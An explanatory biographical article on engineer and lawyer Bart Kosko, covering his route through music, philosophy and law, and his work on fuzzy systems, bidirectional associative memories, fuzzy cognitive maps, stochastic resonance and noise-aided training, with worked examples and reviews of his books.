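# Bart Kosko: a career in philosophy, engineering, law and popular science

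## How did Bart Kosko come to engineering, and later to law?

Bart Kosko (born 1960) is an American engineer, lawyer and writer who has worked at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles since 1987. The USC Gould School of Law's *Bart Kosko* page gives his title as Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering and Law. Engineers know him for his research on fuzzy systems, neural networks and the useful effects of noise, and the wider public for his popular books, especially *Fuzzy Thinking* (1993). He has also published two novels.

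Kosko came to USC to compose music but left with degrees in philosophy and economics. He reached engineering through applied mathematics, and at 46 he joined the California bar after studying at an online law school. These changes of field seem less surprising to someone who knows the fuzzy set and the fuzzy rule, the two ideas that underlie much of his technical work.

### Fuzzy sets, fuzzy rules and neural networks

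In an ordinary set, a thing is either a member or not, just as a whole number is either even or not. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, published a paper on sets without this sharp boundary. *How Great was Lotfi Zadeh*, a tribute from the IEEE Computer Society, quotes him as writing that, more often than not, the classes of things people meet in the physical world "do not have precisely defined criteria of membership". Tall people are one such class, since nobody can name the height at which a person becomes tall.

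A fuzzy set gives each object a number from 0 to 1, the degree to which the object belongs. In Wired magazine in 1995, Kosko gave the example of cool air. Air at 65°F is 100 percent cool, and air at 63 or 67 is 80 percent cool. If membership keeps falling by a tenth per degree, air at 60 or 70 is half cool and air at 55 or 75 is not cool at all. The 80 percent is the degree to which the vague word "cool" applies to air known to be at 67, not a probability. The same air is also 20 percent *not* cool, so it belongs partly to the set and partly to the set's opposite, which classical logic forbids.

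A fuzzy rule ties one fuzzy set to another: if the air is cool, run the fan slowly. Take a controller with two rules, one that calls for fan speed 20 when the air is cool and one that calls for 80 when it is warm. Let "warm" rise exactly as "cool" falls, so that air at 75 is fully warm. At 69 degrees the air is then 0.6 cool and 0.4 warm. Both rules apply, each in part, and the system averages their outputs by weight:

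0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 12 + 32 = 44.

At 70 degrees the weights are equal and the fan runs at 50. The fan speeds up by 6 for every degree, whereas a simple on-off controller would jump from 20 to 80 at some threshold. When the weights do not add up to 1, the system divides the weighted sum by their total, so air that was 0.6 cool and 0.2 warm would give 28 divided by 0.8, or 35. A collection of such rules is called a fuzzy system. It is appealing partly because an engineer can write the rules in ordinary words before knowing any equation for the room.

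A neural network, by contrast, is a web of simple switch-like units whose connection strengths a computer learns from data.

### From composition to an engineering doctorate

Kosko came to USC from Kansas on a scholarship for music composition, according to the engineering school's notice, USC Viterbi's *Kosko receives Hebb Award from International Neural Network Society* (2023). His publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Bart Kosko*, calls him an "award-winning composer". But the two bachelor's degrees he earned at USC in 1982 were in philosophy and mathematically oriented economics.

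Kosko's later network models drew on both philosophy and economics, according to USC Viterbi. John Stuart Mill's philosophy inspired one learning rule, and the way prices settle in large markets inspired a family of memory networks. This is a university's account of a prize-winner, written some four decades after his degrees, and careers usually look more planned in hindsight. Still, the economics link is easy to believe. Students of mathematical economics learn to ask whether a system with many interacting parts will come to rest, and where, and almost the same mathematics applies to a network of neurons.

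Kosko earned a master's degree in applied mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1983 and a doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California, Irvine, under Allen Stubberud in 1987. While working on the doctorate, Kosko sought out Zadeh, 400 miles north in Berkeley, as a dissertation adviser.

Kosko's choice of fuzzy logic was not obviously prudent, because the field had prominent critics in the United States. It had been more welcome in China, Japan and Korea, and Japanese engineers used it to make the trains of the Sendai subway start and stop smoothly. William Kahan thought it solved nothing that ordinary logic could not, and worried that it would encourage imprecise thinking. Robert Kalman, quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, called fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". Kalman's criticism was especially relevant to Kosko, who made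 his early reputation in a fuzzy version of Kalman's own subject. Engineers use the Kalman filter to estimate a hidden quantity, such as the true position of an aircraft, from imperfect measurements. The speaker biographies in *Workshop on Fuzzy Control Systems and Space Station Applications* (Aisawa and Faltisco, 1990) describe Kosko as best known for fundamental contributions to "Fuzzy Estimation Theory".

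### The San Diego conference of 1987

Neural networks were the more fashionable half of Kosko's interests. John Hopfield at Caltech had shown how analog circuits could carry out neuron-like operations, and in 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues had demonstrated backpropagation, which is still the standard method of training layered networks. The leading researchers met at Snowbird, Utah, by invitation only. Kosko and Robert Hecht-Nielsen, then at the aerospace and electronics company TRW, wanted a meeting that anyone could attend. Marks (2010) describes what happened next in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots*. He saw it closely because the new IEEE committee elected him its secretary that summer.

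The two approached the San Diego section of the IEEE, which agreed to sponsor the first IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks, but IEEE rules did not allow a local section to sponsor an international conference. The institute's Technical Activities Board made the meeting legitimate after the fact by forming a Neural Networks Committee, with ten IEEE societies as charter members. The committee became a council in 1990 and, after another change of status, took the name IEEE Computational Intelligence Society in 2003.

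The conference ran from 21 to 24 June 1987 at the Town & Country Hotel. IEEE's *Conference Announcement* invited "neural network enthusiasts in industry, academia, and government worldwide" and promised exhibits from about 30 companies and organizations. The program listed plenary talks by Hopfield, Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen, Carver Mead and Bernard Widrow. Session topics included optical computers, robotics, speech recognition and neurobiology.

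Wired named Kosko as the conference chair, but three records from the field name Grossberg, a theorist at Boston University: Marks's history, the original announcement, and the International Neural Network Society's list of past meetings, *International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) Past Conferences*. They differ only about Kosko's title. Marks lists him as chair of the program committee, and the other two list him as organizing chair. The 1990 biography in Aisawa and Faltisco settles this by giving him both jobs, "Program and Organizing Chairman". Wired's version is therefore inexact but not baseless, since Grossberg presided and Kosko did much of the work of organizing the meeting.

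The timing was good, because in 1988 the IEEE published more papers on neural networks than in the three previous years combined, by Marks's count. Kosko helped organize the new field's conferences. He was program chairman of the 1988 conference and, with the Berkeley neuroscientist Walter Freeman, program co-chairman of the joint conference in San Diego in June 1990. That year he also chaired the program of a meeting on fuzzy logic and neural networks in Iizuka, Japan.

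### Posts at USC

USC hired Kosko in 1987, the year of his doctorate and the conference, for a new program in Neural, Informational and Behavioral Sciences. By November 1990 he was an assistant professor of electrical engineering and a Shell Oil Faculty Fellow. He was also an associate editor of *Neural Networks* and of the IEEE's journal on neural networks, and an elected governor of the International Neural Network Society.

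The workshop where he appeared that month gives some idea of his standing. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas held it with NASA's Ames Research Center to find out whether fuzzy control could help run Space Station Freedom, the planned American station. Company engineers brought problems such as holding the station's orientation, guiding a spacecraft to a rendezvous and damping the shaking of a flexible robot arm. The panel of experts included Zadeh and Michio Sugeno, whose book on fuzzy control had been a best seller in Japan. Kosko, three years after his doctorate, supplied the theory. His papers introducing fuzzy sets take up nearly 200 pages of the 447-page workshop volume.

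Fuzzy methods were still an odd thing for an American engineer to sell. Only a year earlier, Time magazine had called fuzzy thinking "oddball" in an article that Marks preserves.

Kosko's other base at the university is the Signal and Image Processing Institute, a research group more than 50 years old that works on tasks such as medical imaging, video coding and speech. Wired reported that Kosko directed it. USC's current page for the institute lists Kosko among the faculty and Justin Haldar as director, and names no earlier directors. Wired may well be right about an earlier period, which the page neither confirms nor rules out.

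### Law school online

Kosko earned his law degree from Concord Law School, the first fully online law school in the United States. It opened in October 1998 with 33 students and two professors, when only about a quarter of American households had someone using the internet at home. These figures come from *Purdue Global's Concord Law School celebrates 25 years of audacity*, an anniversary notice from Purdue University, which later acquired the school. Concord charged about a third as much as a traditional law school and aimed at people who could not attend classes in person on a fixed schedule, especially working adults. Kosko, a professor with a full-time engineering post, fit that description.

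Concord was inexpensive and flexible, but it lacked the approval of the American Bar Association (ABA), which American states generally require of a law school before its graduates can sit the bar examination. As late as 2018, when Purdue took Concord over, California was the only state that let its graduates sit the examination, according to ABA Journal's *Purdue acquires online-only Concord Law School*. Until August 2020, Concord was registered with California's Committee of Bar Examiners but not accredited by it, according to Purdue Global's history of the school, although a national body for distance education had accredited it. Its students therefore had to pass California's First-Year Law Students' Examination, known as the "baby bar", before they could continue, as The National Jurist's *Three Online Law Schools Get Full California Accreditation* explains.

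The bar examination was also difficult for Concord graduates. Of the 77 who sat it in California in July 2016, 16 percent passed. That figure covers one sitting, ten years after Kosko's admission, and earlier classes may have done better or worse. Concord's degree was online, but its students faced two state examinations, the second of which is the one every other would-be California lawyer takes.

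Kosko earned a law degree from Concord between late 1998, when the school opened, and the middle of 2006. The State Bar of California's profile, *Bart Kosko # 243700*, lists Concord as the law school and 6 July 2006 as the date of admission. A date near the end of that period is much more likely, because in the fall of 2006 a reviewer in the engineering school's magazine, USC Viterbi Engineer (2006), called Kosko a "polymath" who had "recently added a law degree".

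Kosko's law license is still active. The bar lists his address as the electrical engineering department, and he has reported no areas of practice. Reporting them is voluntary, so the listing is only weak evidence that he does not have a caseload. He did get some experience of daily legal work as a part-time law clerk in the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office.

The law school appointment is harder to date. In a short news item for the engineering school in May 2008, Mankin (2008) introduced Kosko as a member of the electrical engineering department and a licensed attorney, but did not mention a post in law. An omission from such a short item is weak evidence, but it suggests that the appointment came after 2008. Kosko held the joint title by 2023.

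### Intellectual property and honors

Kosko's university work visibly overlapped with law on the question of who owns what professors make. He was the founding chair of the Intellectual Property Committee of USC's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty. There he helped define and negotiate a new copyright policy for courseware, the materials teachers prepare for their classes. He had earlier helped with the university's patent policy. These rules determine whether a recorded lecture or a laboratory invention belongs to its creator or the employer, so a negotiator who could read both patents and contracts had an advantage. It is not clear from the dates whether the committee work led Kosko to law or his legal training led him to the committee.

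On 7 May 2008 the senate gave Kosko one of three excellence awards, based on a poll of faculty across the university. The commendation cited "exceptional contributions to faculty governance" and advocacy of intellectual-property rights for faculty and students, so the award was for service, not research. A year earlier, USC's chapter of the honor society Phi Kappa Phi had given him a faculty recognition award for his book *Noise*.

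IEEE.tv's *Bart Kosko* biography lists research honors from three professional societies: fellowships of the IEEE, the International Neural Network Society and the International Fuzzy Systems Association. The criteria for these fellowships differ. The neural network society chooses its fellows from former members of its board of governors, for service as well as scientific achievement, according to its *INNS College of Fellows Members*. Its other fellows include Grossberg and James McClelland, Rumelhart's collaborator, and its deceased fellows include Zadeh, Hecht-Nielsen and Kohonen.

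The same society gave Kosko its Hebb Award, for career-long contributions to the study of how neural networks learn. The award is named after Donald Hebb, the Canadian neuroscientist behind the idea that "neurons that fire together wire together". It appears under two dates because the society lists it under 2022 but presented it in June 2023, at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Queensland, Australia. The conference's list of past meetings begins with San Diego in 1987.

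## What did Kosko contribute to neural networks, fuzzy systems and the study of noise?

Kosko's best-known neural network is the bidirectional associative memory (BAM), which stores pairs of patterns and recalls either one from the other, much as a person can recall a name from a face or a face from a name. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a different kind of memory, still compares its design with the BAM. It dates the BAM to 1988, but Kosko had already described the network in the journal Applied Optics in December 1987.

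### A memory that runs in both directions

A BAM has two layers of neurons, each either on (1) or off (−1), with a weight on the connection between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Kosko, in *Adaptive bidirectional associative memories*, looked for the simplest way to set those weights. For each pair, multiply every entry of the first pattern by every entry of the second, which gives a grid of numbers called an outer product. Then add up the grids. Take these two pairs:

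x1 = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) with y1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)

x2 = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) with y2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The summed grid, M, has the rows (2, 0, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2, 0), (2, 0, 0, −2), (−2, 0, 0, 2), (0, −2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 0, 2).

Flipping the first entry of x1 gives a damaged input, (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). When the first layer holds this input, the weighted sums that reach the second layer are (4, 4, −4, −4), or 4·y1. Each neuron keeps only the sign of its sum, so the second layer now holds y1. Sending y1 back through the same weights gives (4, 4, 4, −4, −4, −4), or 4·x1, and taking the signs restores x1 after one round trip. Further trips change nothing.

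The repair works because the damaged pattern still agrees with x1 in five places and disagrees in one, for a score of 4. It agrees with x2 in three places and disagrees in three, so the second pair adds nothing to the sum. In most real cases the other pairs do add something, and this crosstalk limits the memory.

Kosko proved that the passing back and forth always settles. He gave each state of the network an energy, E = −xMyᵀ, which is minus the total agreement between the two layers and the weights. In the example, the energy is −16 when y1 first appears and −24 once x1 is whole again. A neuron changes state only to match the sign of its input, so every change lowers the energy, which cannot fall below a fixed minimum. The proof holds for any grid of weights M, as long as the layers take turns.

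The guarantee that the network will settle doesn't specify where. In a later review, *Bidirectional Associative Memories*, Kosko (2021) compared it to knowing that an airplane will land at an airport without knowing which one. The 1987 paper contains an example in which the network settles in an unexpected place. In the notation used here, the input (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) differs from x2 in three places and from x1 in five, so one would expect it to call up x2. Instead, it calls up the negatives of x1 and y1, because storing a pair by this method always stores its negative too.

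Kosko estimated that for reliable recall the number of pairs must stay below the size of the smaller layer, four in this example. This is a rule of thumb, and some sets of pairs exceed that limit. In the 2021 review, a BAM with four neurons in each layer held eight of the sixteen pairs in a test set, though extensive simulations never got it to hold more. For large networks and random patterns, Shouno, Kido and Okada, in *Analysis of Bidirectional Associative Memory using SCSNA and Statistical Neurodynamics*, put the limit at about 0.2 pairs per neuron in a layer if some errors are acceptable, or about 200 pairs for layers of 1,000. If recall must be perfect, the number grows only in proportion to N/log N for layers of N neurons, a result they credit to Haines and Hecht-Nielsen, the latter Kosko's partner in organizing the San Diego conference. In their own simulation, a BAM with 10,000 neurons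 per layer and 1,500 stored pairs recovered a pattern when somewhat more than 70 percent of the starting entries were right, and failed at 65 percent.

Newer designs called dense associative memories hold far more patterns, and their neurons interact in larger groups instead of two at a time. In *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues (2026) give a capacity that grows as N³/ln N for groups of four when "on" and "off" are equally common in the patterns. When they are not, capacity grows no faster than N² unless the designer adds a correcting term.

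Kosko's own remedy was to add a hidden layer between the two outer ones and train the network with a form of backpropagation that runs in both directions. With five hidden neurons, such a network learned all sixteen pairs that the two-layer version could not. It needs much more computation, however, and the proof that every network settles may no longer apply. The plain BAM now seems to serve mainly as a reference point for theorists.

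### Learning from change

The weights described so far stay fixed during recall, but in the adaptive BAM they change along with the neurons' activities. Each weight moves gradually toward the product of the activities of the two neurons it connects, and decays if they are inactive. If both activities stay at 1 and the weight starts at 0, it reaches 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three. Learning in a feedback network can disrupt the patterns that the new weights are meant to store. Kosko proved that under this rule the neurons and weights settle into a stable state together. USC Viterbi reported that the idea of market equilibrium influenced these networks.

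The rule that Kosko drew from John Stuart Mill is called differential Hebbian learning. Kosko's version of Hebb's rule, from 1986, strengthens a connection when the activities of two neurons *change* together:

change in weight = −weight + (change in first signal × change in second signal)

If one signal rises by 2 while the other rises by 3, the product of the changes is 6, which pushes the weight up. If one rises while the other falls, the product is negative and pushes the weight down. Two signals that are both high but steady don't push the weight either way, whereas plain Hebbian learning would strengthen the connection between them. Mill had argued that when one thing varies whenever another does, some causal link connects them. Like Mill's method, the rule doesn't distinguish a cause from something that merely varies with it, so two effects of the same hidden cause will look linked.

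### Fuzzy cognitive maps

In the same year, 1986, Kosko published a way to draw causes and then run the drawing. A fuzzy cognitive map (FCM) is a set of nodes joined by arrows, each with a weight from −1 to 1 for how strongly one thing raises or lowers another. Unlike many causal diagrams, it may contain loops. Its state at the next step follows from its state now:

Cⱼ(t+1) = Φ( Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) · wᵢⱼ )

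Here Cᵢ(t) is the activity of node i at step t, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and Φ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose that advertising raises sales, sales raise profit and profit raises advertising, each with weight 1, and that Φ switches a node on when its input exceeds one half. If only advertising starts on, the initial state is (1, 0, 0). The next states are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and then (1, 0, 0) again, so the map repeats this three-step limit cycle forever. If all three nodes start on, they stay on, so the same map can give different forecasts from different starting points.

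The method is attractive because an expert can supply the arrows without writing an equation. But the arrows are only as good as the expert's judgment, and a step has no fixed length, so the ring above could turn in a week or a decade. Researchers have still found the method useful for subjects with many opinions but few measurements. Published maps cover the causes of depression, public support for insurgency, and the effects of Brexit on British energy, water and food.

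Kosko based the first published map on a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. Four decades later, he and two colleagues, Akash Kumar Panda and Olaoluwa Adigun, returned to Kissinger's writing, this time using large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to read and write text, to read it.

In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turn three finished maps into prose and then rebuild each map from the prose alone. One was a map of depression with 14 nodes and 180 arrows. From a stiff 824-word description, the model recovered all 14 nodes and 178 arrows. Nearly any dense map would have a similar number of arrows, though, because 14 nodes allow only 182 between them. The more telling result came when the model rewrote the description in natural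 English, which preserved strong links but lost many weak ones. Some nodes also turned into their opposites. For example, "loss of appetite" became "appetite", and the sign of its arrow was reversed to match.

In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) then started from ordinary prose, the 2023 essay "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" by Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. They instructed the model to list the nouns, keep those that can increase or decrease and that affect one another, and check every pair for a causal verb. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a map of 15 nodes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one of 20. Averaging the two gave a mixture of 24 nodes and 52 arrows, so the two maps shared 11 nodes.

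The paper's claim that the machine-made maps behave like human-made ones is based on a much smaller test. A person and Gemini each mapped the same paragraph, about false statements by AI and misinformation online. The person's map had four nodes and five arrows, and Gemini's had five nodes and six arrows. On the four nodes they shared, both maps fell into the same two-step cycle. The match required some interpretation, since the person had written "ChatGPT citations" where Gemini had "lack of citations". One of Gemini's arrows also appears to have the wrong sign in the paper. According to the source sentence, a lack of citations makes truth hard to discern, but the arrow from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" is negative, which would mean that a lack of citations reduces the difficulty. This may be an error in the write-up.

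Four on-off nodes have only sixteen possible states, so a shared two-step cycle is weak evidence. The test also did not include a human map of the whole essay. Forecasts for the whole essay depended on the method. Gemini's 15-node map ran through a four-step cycle of AI adoption and social change, while the mixture alternated between "human knowledge" and "human understanding". A test on one essay can show that an LLM can build a working map, but not that the map is right or that the method would do as well on a less orderly writer's text.

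### What fuzzy rules can approximate

Kosko's main theorem about fuzzy systems, published in 1994, states that an additive fuzzy system, such as the fan controller described earlier, can in principle approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough if-then rules.

The function y = x² between 0 and 1 shows why. A fuzzy system can approximate it with three triangular fuzzy sets centered on 0, 0.5 and 1, and three rules that output 0, 0.25 and 1, the true values at those points. At x = 0.25 the first two rules apply equally, so the system outputs 0.125 instead of the true value, 0.0625. With five sets spaced 0.25 apart, the worst error drops from 0.0625 to about 0.0156. A continuous function changes little over a short enough distance, so when the sets are narrow, every rule that applies gives nearly the right value, and so does their average.

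Kosko pictured each rule as a patch that covers part of the function's graph. The number of rules needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five fuzzy sets for each input, one input needs 5 rules, two need 25 and six need 15,625. Kosko wrote in *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems* (1998) that the count grows on the order of k raised to the power n + p − 1, for n inputs and p outputs, and he called this rule explosion. His example was a car air conditioner with five sets for temperature and three for humidity, which would need 15 rules to cover every combination. With a few more sensors, there would be too many rules to write by hand.

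To limit the rule explosion, Kosko proposed placing rules at the peaks and valleys of the function, where they matter most, and letting the system average between them. Learning from data can move the patches toward those places. But he conceded that even optimal rules only ease the explosion. An engineer who already knew the exact function could choose sets that avoid it, but would then have no reason to approximate the function.

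The theorem therefore justified fuzzy systems but gave no reason to prefer them, since neural networks have the same power of approximation, as Kosko himself noted. Other researchers soon questioned the value of such results. *Are fuzzy systems universal approximators?* (1999) reviewed them critically, and Kuncheva (2000), in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?*, worked out when a class of fuzzy classifiers becomes a lookup table. A table with enough entries can match anything, and covering a graph with ever smaller patches eventually produces such a table.

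In practice, fuzzy systems did best where the number of rules had not yet exploded. By 1998 manufacturers had put them in washing machines, microwave ovens, camcorders, car transmissions and subway brakes, usually by reprogramming an existing chip. These controllers had few inputs, and it helped that their rules could be written in plain words. Deep neural networks did better on images and language, which involve thousands of inputs. In *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, Kosko (2018) recast the rules as a mixture of probability distributions governed by "meta-rules". The number of meta-rules grows only linearly with the number of distributions, although the rules beneath them may still involve many dimensions.

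### When noise helps

Stochastic resonance is the effect by which some added noise helps a system detect a faint signal. *Adaptive Stochastic Resonance*, by Mitaim and Kosko, traces the name to a 1981 physics article. Climate scientists soon used the idea to suggest how random disturbances might amplify small variations in the Earth's orbit into ice ages, a conjecture that remained in dispute. Kosko did not discover the effect, but he found a simple, general condition for when it occurs.

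Some noise can help a neuron distinguish weak signals, but too much makes them hard to tell apart. For example, a neuron might fire when its input reaches 1 and receive a signal of either +0.5 or −0.5. Without noise it never fires, so its output doesn't show which signal it received. If bell-curve noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, the neuron fires about 16 percent of the time with the +0.5 signal and about 0.1 percent with the −0.5 signal. Firing is then strong evidence of +0.5. If the standard deviation rises to 5, the rates become about 46 and 38 percent, and firing is only weak evidence of +0.5.

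Kosko and Mitaim (2003), in *Stochastic resonance in noisy threshold neurons*, proved that this happens for almost any kind of noise, not only the bell curve. For a threshold θ and signals ±A, they required that:

- the signal be too weak to cross the threshold alone (A < θ);
- the output depend at least somewhat on the input once noise is present;
- the noise have finite variance and an average outside the interval from θ − A to θ + A.

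With a threshold of 1 and signals of ±0.5, the forbidden interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The proof shows that as permitted noise shrinks to zero, the neuron gives the same output for both signals, so the information it transmits also falls to zero. Since the neuron transmits some information at a higher noise level, adding noise must increase transmission somewhere in between. A companion theorem covers a broad family of noise with extreme spikes and infinite variance. Neither theorem guarantees a large gain, although the gain was visible in all of Kosko and Mitaim's simulations.

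Kosko and Mitaim (2004), in *Robust stochastic resonance for simple threshold neurons*, added the converse, that noise gives no benefit when its average lies inside the interval. Noise with an average of 1 amounts to a constant push of 1 plus random variation around it. The push alone lifts the two signals to 1.5 and 0.5, on either side of the threshold, so the neuron tells them apart perfectly. Adding random variation can only cause errors. An engineer who is free to add a constant, or to lower the threshold, therefore needs no noise. The benefit matters for systems whose thresholds are hard to adjust, such as a living nerve cell.

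Later work extended the theorem to other settings. *Quantum Forbidden-Interval Theorems for Stochastic Resonance* (2008) gives a version for quantum communication. In *Applications of forbidden interval theorems in stochastic resonance*, Kosko, Lee and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to carbon nanotube detectors and models of the retina. *Extending stochastic resonance for neuron models to general Levy noise* built on a result by Kosko and Ashok Patel, removing its restriction on the size of the random jumps. The theorems are most useful as a screening test, which designers can use before any experiment to decide whether to look for a noise benefit.

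### Noise in the training of neural networks

Kosko's group next asked whether noise could speed up learning. They began with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a statistical model when some data are missing. EM alternates between estimating the missing data and adjusting the model, and it can be slow. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (Osoba, 2013), a doctoral thesis that Kosko supervised, gave a condition under which adding noise to the data makes each round improve the model's fit more on average. Roughly, the noisy data must be at least as probable under the current model as the original data.

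For a model made of several bell curves, noise n added to a data point y meets the condition if n² ≤ 2n(μ − y) for the center μ of every curve. If the point is at 2 and the curves are centered on 5 and 8, any noise from 0 to 6 qualifies. If the point is at 6, between the centers, only zero qualifies. This is noise in a special sense, since it can't move the point farther from any center.

The link to neural networks came from a proof that backpropagation is a form of EM, with the hidden neurons as the missing data. This let Osoba derive a noise test for backpropagation. He trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Cross entropy measures how badly the network's predicted probabilities fit the right answers, and adding noise to the target outputs lowered it by a median of 4.2 percent per iteration compared with ordinary training.

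That result is now mainly of historical interest. The network was tiny, and the figure measures fit to the training images, not accuracy on new digits. A faster fall in training error is useful when training takes weeks, and Osoba's stated aim was to speed up such training. But the thesis also identified an obstacle to scaling, because the method relied on random sampling of the hidden neurons' states, and that approximation worsened quickly as the number of neurons grew. The gains were largest when data were scarce, whereas the field went on to train on enormous datasets.

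In 2023, USC Viterbi still listed the use of noise to boost backpropagation among Kosko's achievements. Engineers now train neural networks on random batches of examples and often switch off random neurons to prevent overfitting, but these techniques have other origins and do not use Kosko's test. Among the methods described here, simple fuzzy controllers reached the most users, and researchers still use fuzzy cognitive maps to model systems they cannot easily measure.

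## What do Kosko's books argue, and how were they received?

Kosko's first book, *Neural Networks and Fuzzy Systems* (1991), is a textbook for engineering students. Engineers usually start with an equation that describes the machine they want to control. Kosko argued that neural networks and fuzzy systems let them skip that step, because each can use examples or rules to estimate how outputs depend on inputs. One chapter applies both to backing a truck up to a loading dock. With five fuzzy sets for the truck's position and seven for its angle, 35 rules cover every combination, and none contains an equation of motion.

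### *Fuzzy Thinking* and its reviewers

Two years later Kosko presented the fuzzy half of the textbook to general readers in *Fuzzy Thinking* (1993), which became an international best-seller. He contrasts Aristotle, for whom a thing is either A or not-A, with the Buddha, whom he credits with a logic that allows both. His main example is an apple eaten bite by bite. It starts as an apple and ends as nothing, but no single bite marks the point where it stops being an apple, and he writes that "the half apple fails all-or-none descriptions."

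Kosko then applies the idea and his approximation theorem to the abortion debate and the existence of God. The theorem can't help much with either. Someone could draw a curve for the degree to which a fetus is a living person, rising from 0 at conception to 1 at birth, and the theorem guarantees that enough fuzzy rules will approximate it. But it guarantees the same for every other continuous curve, so it can't settle the disagreement about abortion, which is over which curve is right.

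In *When young logic goes grey*, a review for the Independent, Danah Zohar (1994) called the book "exciting and truly revolutionary" but found its moral and political part "the least rigorous and least interesting". She also objected that science and daily life still need precise either-or thinking. Publishers Weekly (1993) praised Kosko for "style and risk". Kirkus Reviews (1993) judged the book "probably the best primer around", ahead of a rival by Daniel McNeill and Paul Freiberger, but complained of "passion and posturing" and expected the constant attacks on Western logic to put readers off. The publisher of the digital edition quotes the Kirkus praise but omits the words just before it, "for all the self-indulgence".

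Zohar made two mistakes that other people have made too. She wrote that a digital computer could not time a traffic light smoothly, although most fuzzy controllers ran on ordinary digital chips. She also called Kosko one of the originators of fuzzy logic. Skeptic magazine went further in a lecture announcement, claiming that he "introduced the revolutionary concept of fuzzy logic". Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, when Kosko was five, and the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had worked on logics with many truth values before that. Much of the announcement matches the synopsis of a later Kosko book at the bookseller Powell's, so the error may have begun in publicity copy. The nickname that Kirkus repeated, the "St. Paul" of fuzziness, is closer to the truth, since Paul spread a doctrine that someone else had founded.

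### How fuzzy is a fuzzy set?

*Fuzzy Thinking* depends on the claim that vagueness differs from chance. Zadeh had taken this view from the start, calling the fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature" in his 1965 paper (quoted in a comment on Lipton's *Lotfi Zadeh 1921–2017*, 2017). Kosko's *Fuzziness vs. Probability* (1990) made the case at length for specialists.

If there is an even chance that a refrigerator contains an apple, opening the door settles whether it does. If the refrigerator certainly contains half an apple, looking inside settles nothing, because there was no uncertainty. Both cases involve the number one half, but it is a probability only in the first.

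Kosko represented this idea geometrically. A fuzzy set of two objects is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Ordinary sets are the four corners. With three objects the square becomes a cube, and with more, a higher-dimensional cube.

The geometry also gives a measure of how fuzzy a set is. If one person is tall to degree 1/3 and another to degree 3/4, the set of tall people is A = (1/3, 3/4).

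- The complement, "not tall", is (2/3, 1/4).
- The overlap of A and its complement takes the smaller number in each place, (1/3, 1/4), which sums to 7/12.
- The union takes the larger number in each place, (2/3, 3/4), which sums to 17/12.

Dividing the overlap by the union gives 7/17, so A is about 41 percent fuzzy. An ordinary set such as (0, 1) has no overlap with its complement and scores 0 percent. The center of the square, (1/2, 1/2), is its own complement and scores 100 percent. The two sums are also distances measured parallel to the sides of the square. A lies 7/12 from the nearest corner and 17/12 from the farthest.

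Kosko's argument centers on the classic paradoxes. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. If it is, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. When membership has degrees, the puzzle becomes the equation m = 1 − m, where m is the degree of membership, and the answer is one half. This solution is neat, but a paradox returns with the sentence "This sentence is not fully true". If that sentence is half true, it describes itself correctly, so it should be fully true.

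The measure also depends on membership numbers that someone has to choose. Someone must decide, for example, that a person is three-quarters tall before the measure can be used to turn 1/3 and 3/4 into 41 percent.

### Is fuzziness only probability?

The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman had rejected the distinction in 1985. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, he argued that fuzzy methods seem necessary only to people who think a probability must be a frequency, and that probability can serve the same purpose if it is treated as a degree of belief in a statement, given what one knows. For example, if 4 people in 10 would call Bill tall, the probability that the next speaker will call him tall is 0.4, and no fuzzy set is needed.

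Kosko's apple example suggests an answer. Bill's height may be known to the millimeter, which leaves nothing about Bill uncertain, so the 0.4 describes the speakers. Kosko seems right that a question about Bill is different from a question about speakers. But a machine that has to interpret the word "tall" often needs only the answer about speakers, and to that extent Cheeseman is right.

Kosko also tried to reverse the argument. He said that if 7 trials in 10 succeed, the set of all trials is contained to degree 0.7 in the set of successful ones, so a frequency is a fuzzy relation between sets. This works for frequencies, but Cheeseman's probabilities are degrees of belief, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

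Cheeseman added that where the two methods calculate differently, probability theory requires fewer assumptions. If "the air is cool" scores 0.6 and "the air is damp" scores 0.7, the usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the smaller number, 0.6. Probability theory gives only a range, from 0.3 to 0.6, until someone specifies how coolness and dampness are related. The fuzzy rule always gives the top of that range, as though the two overlapped as much as possible. That is an unsupported assumption if the numbers express uncertainty, but if they express degrees, it is a convention that an engineer may adopt or not.

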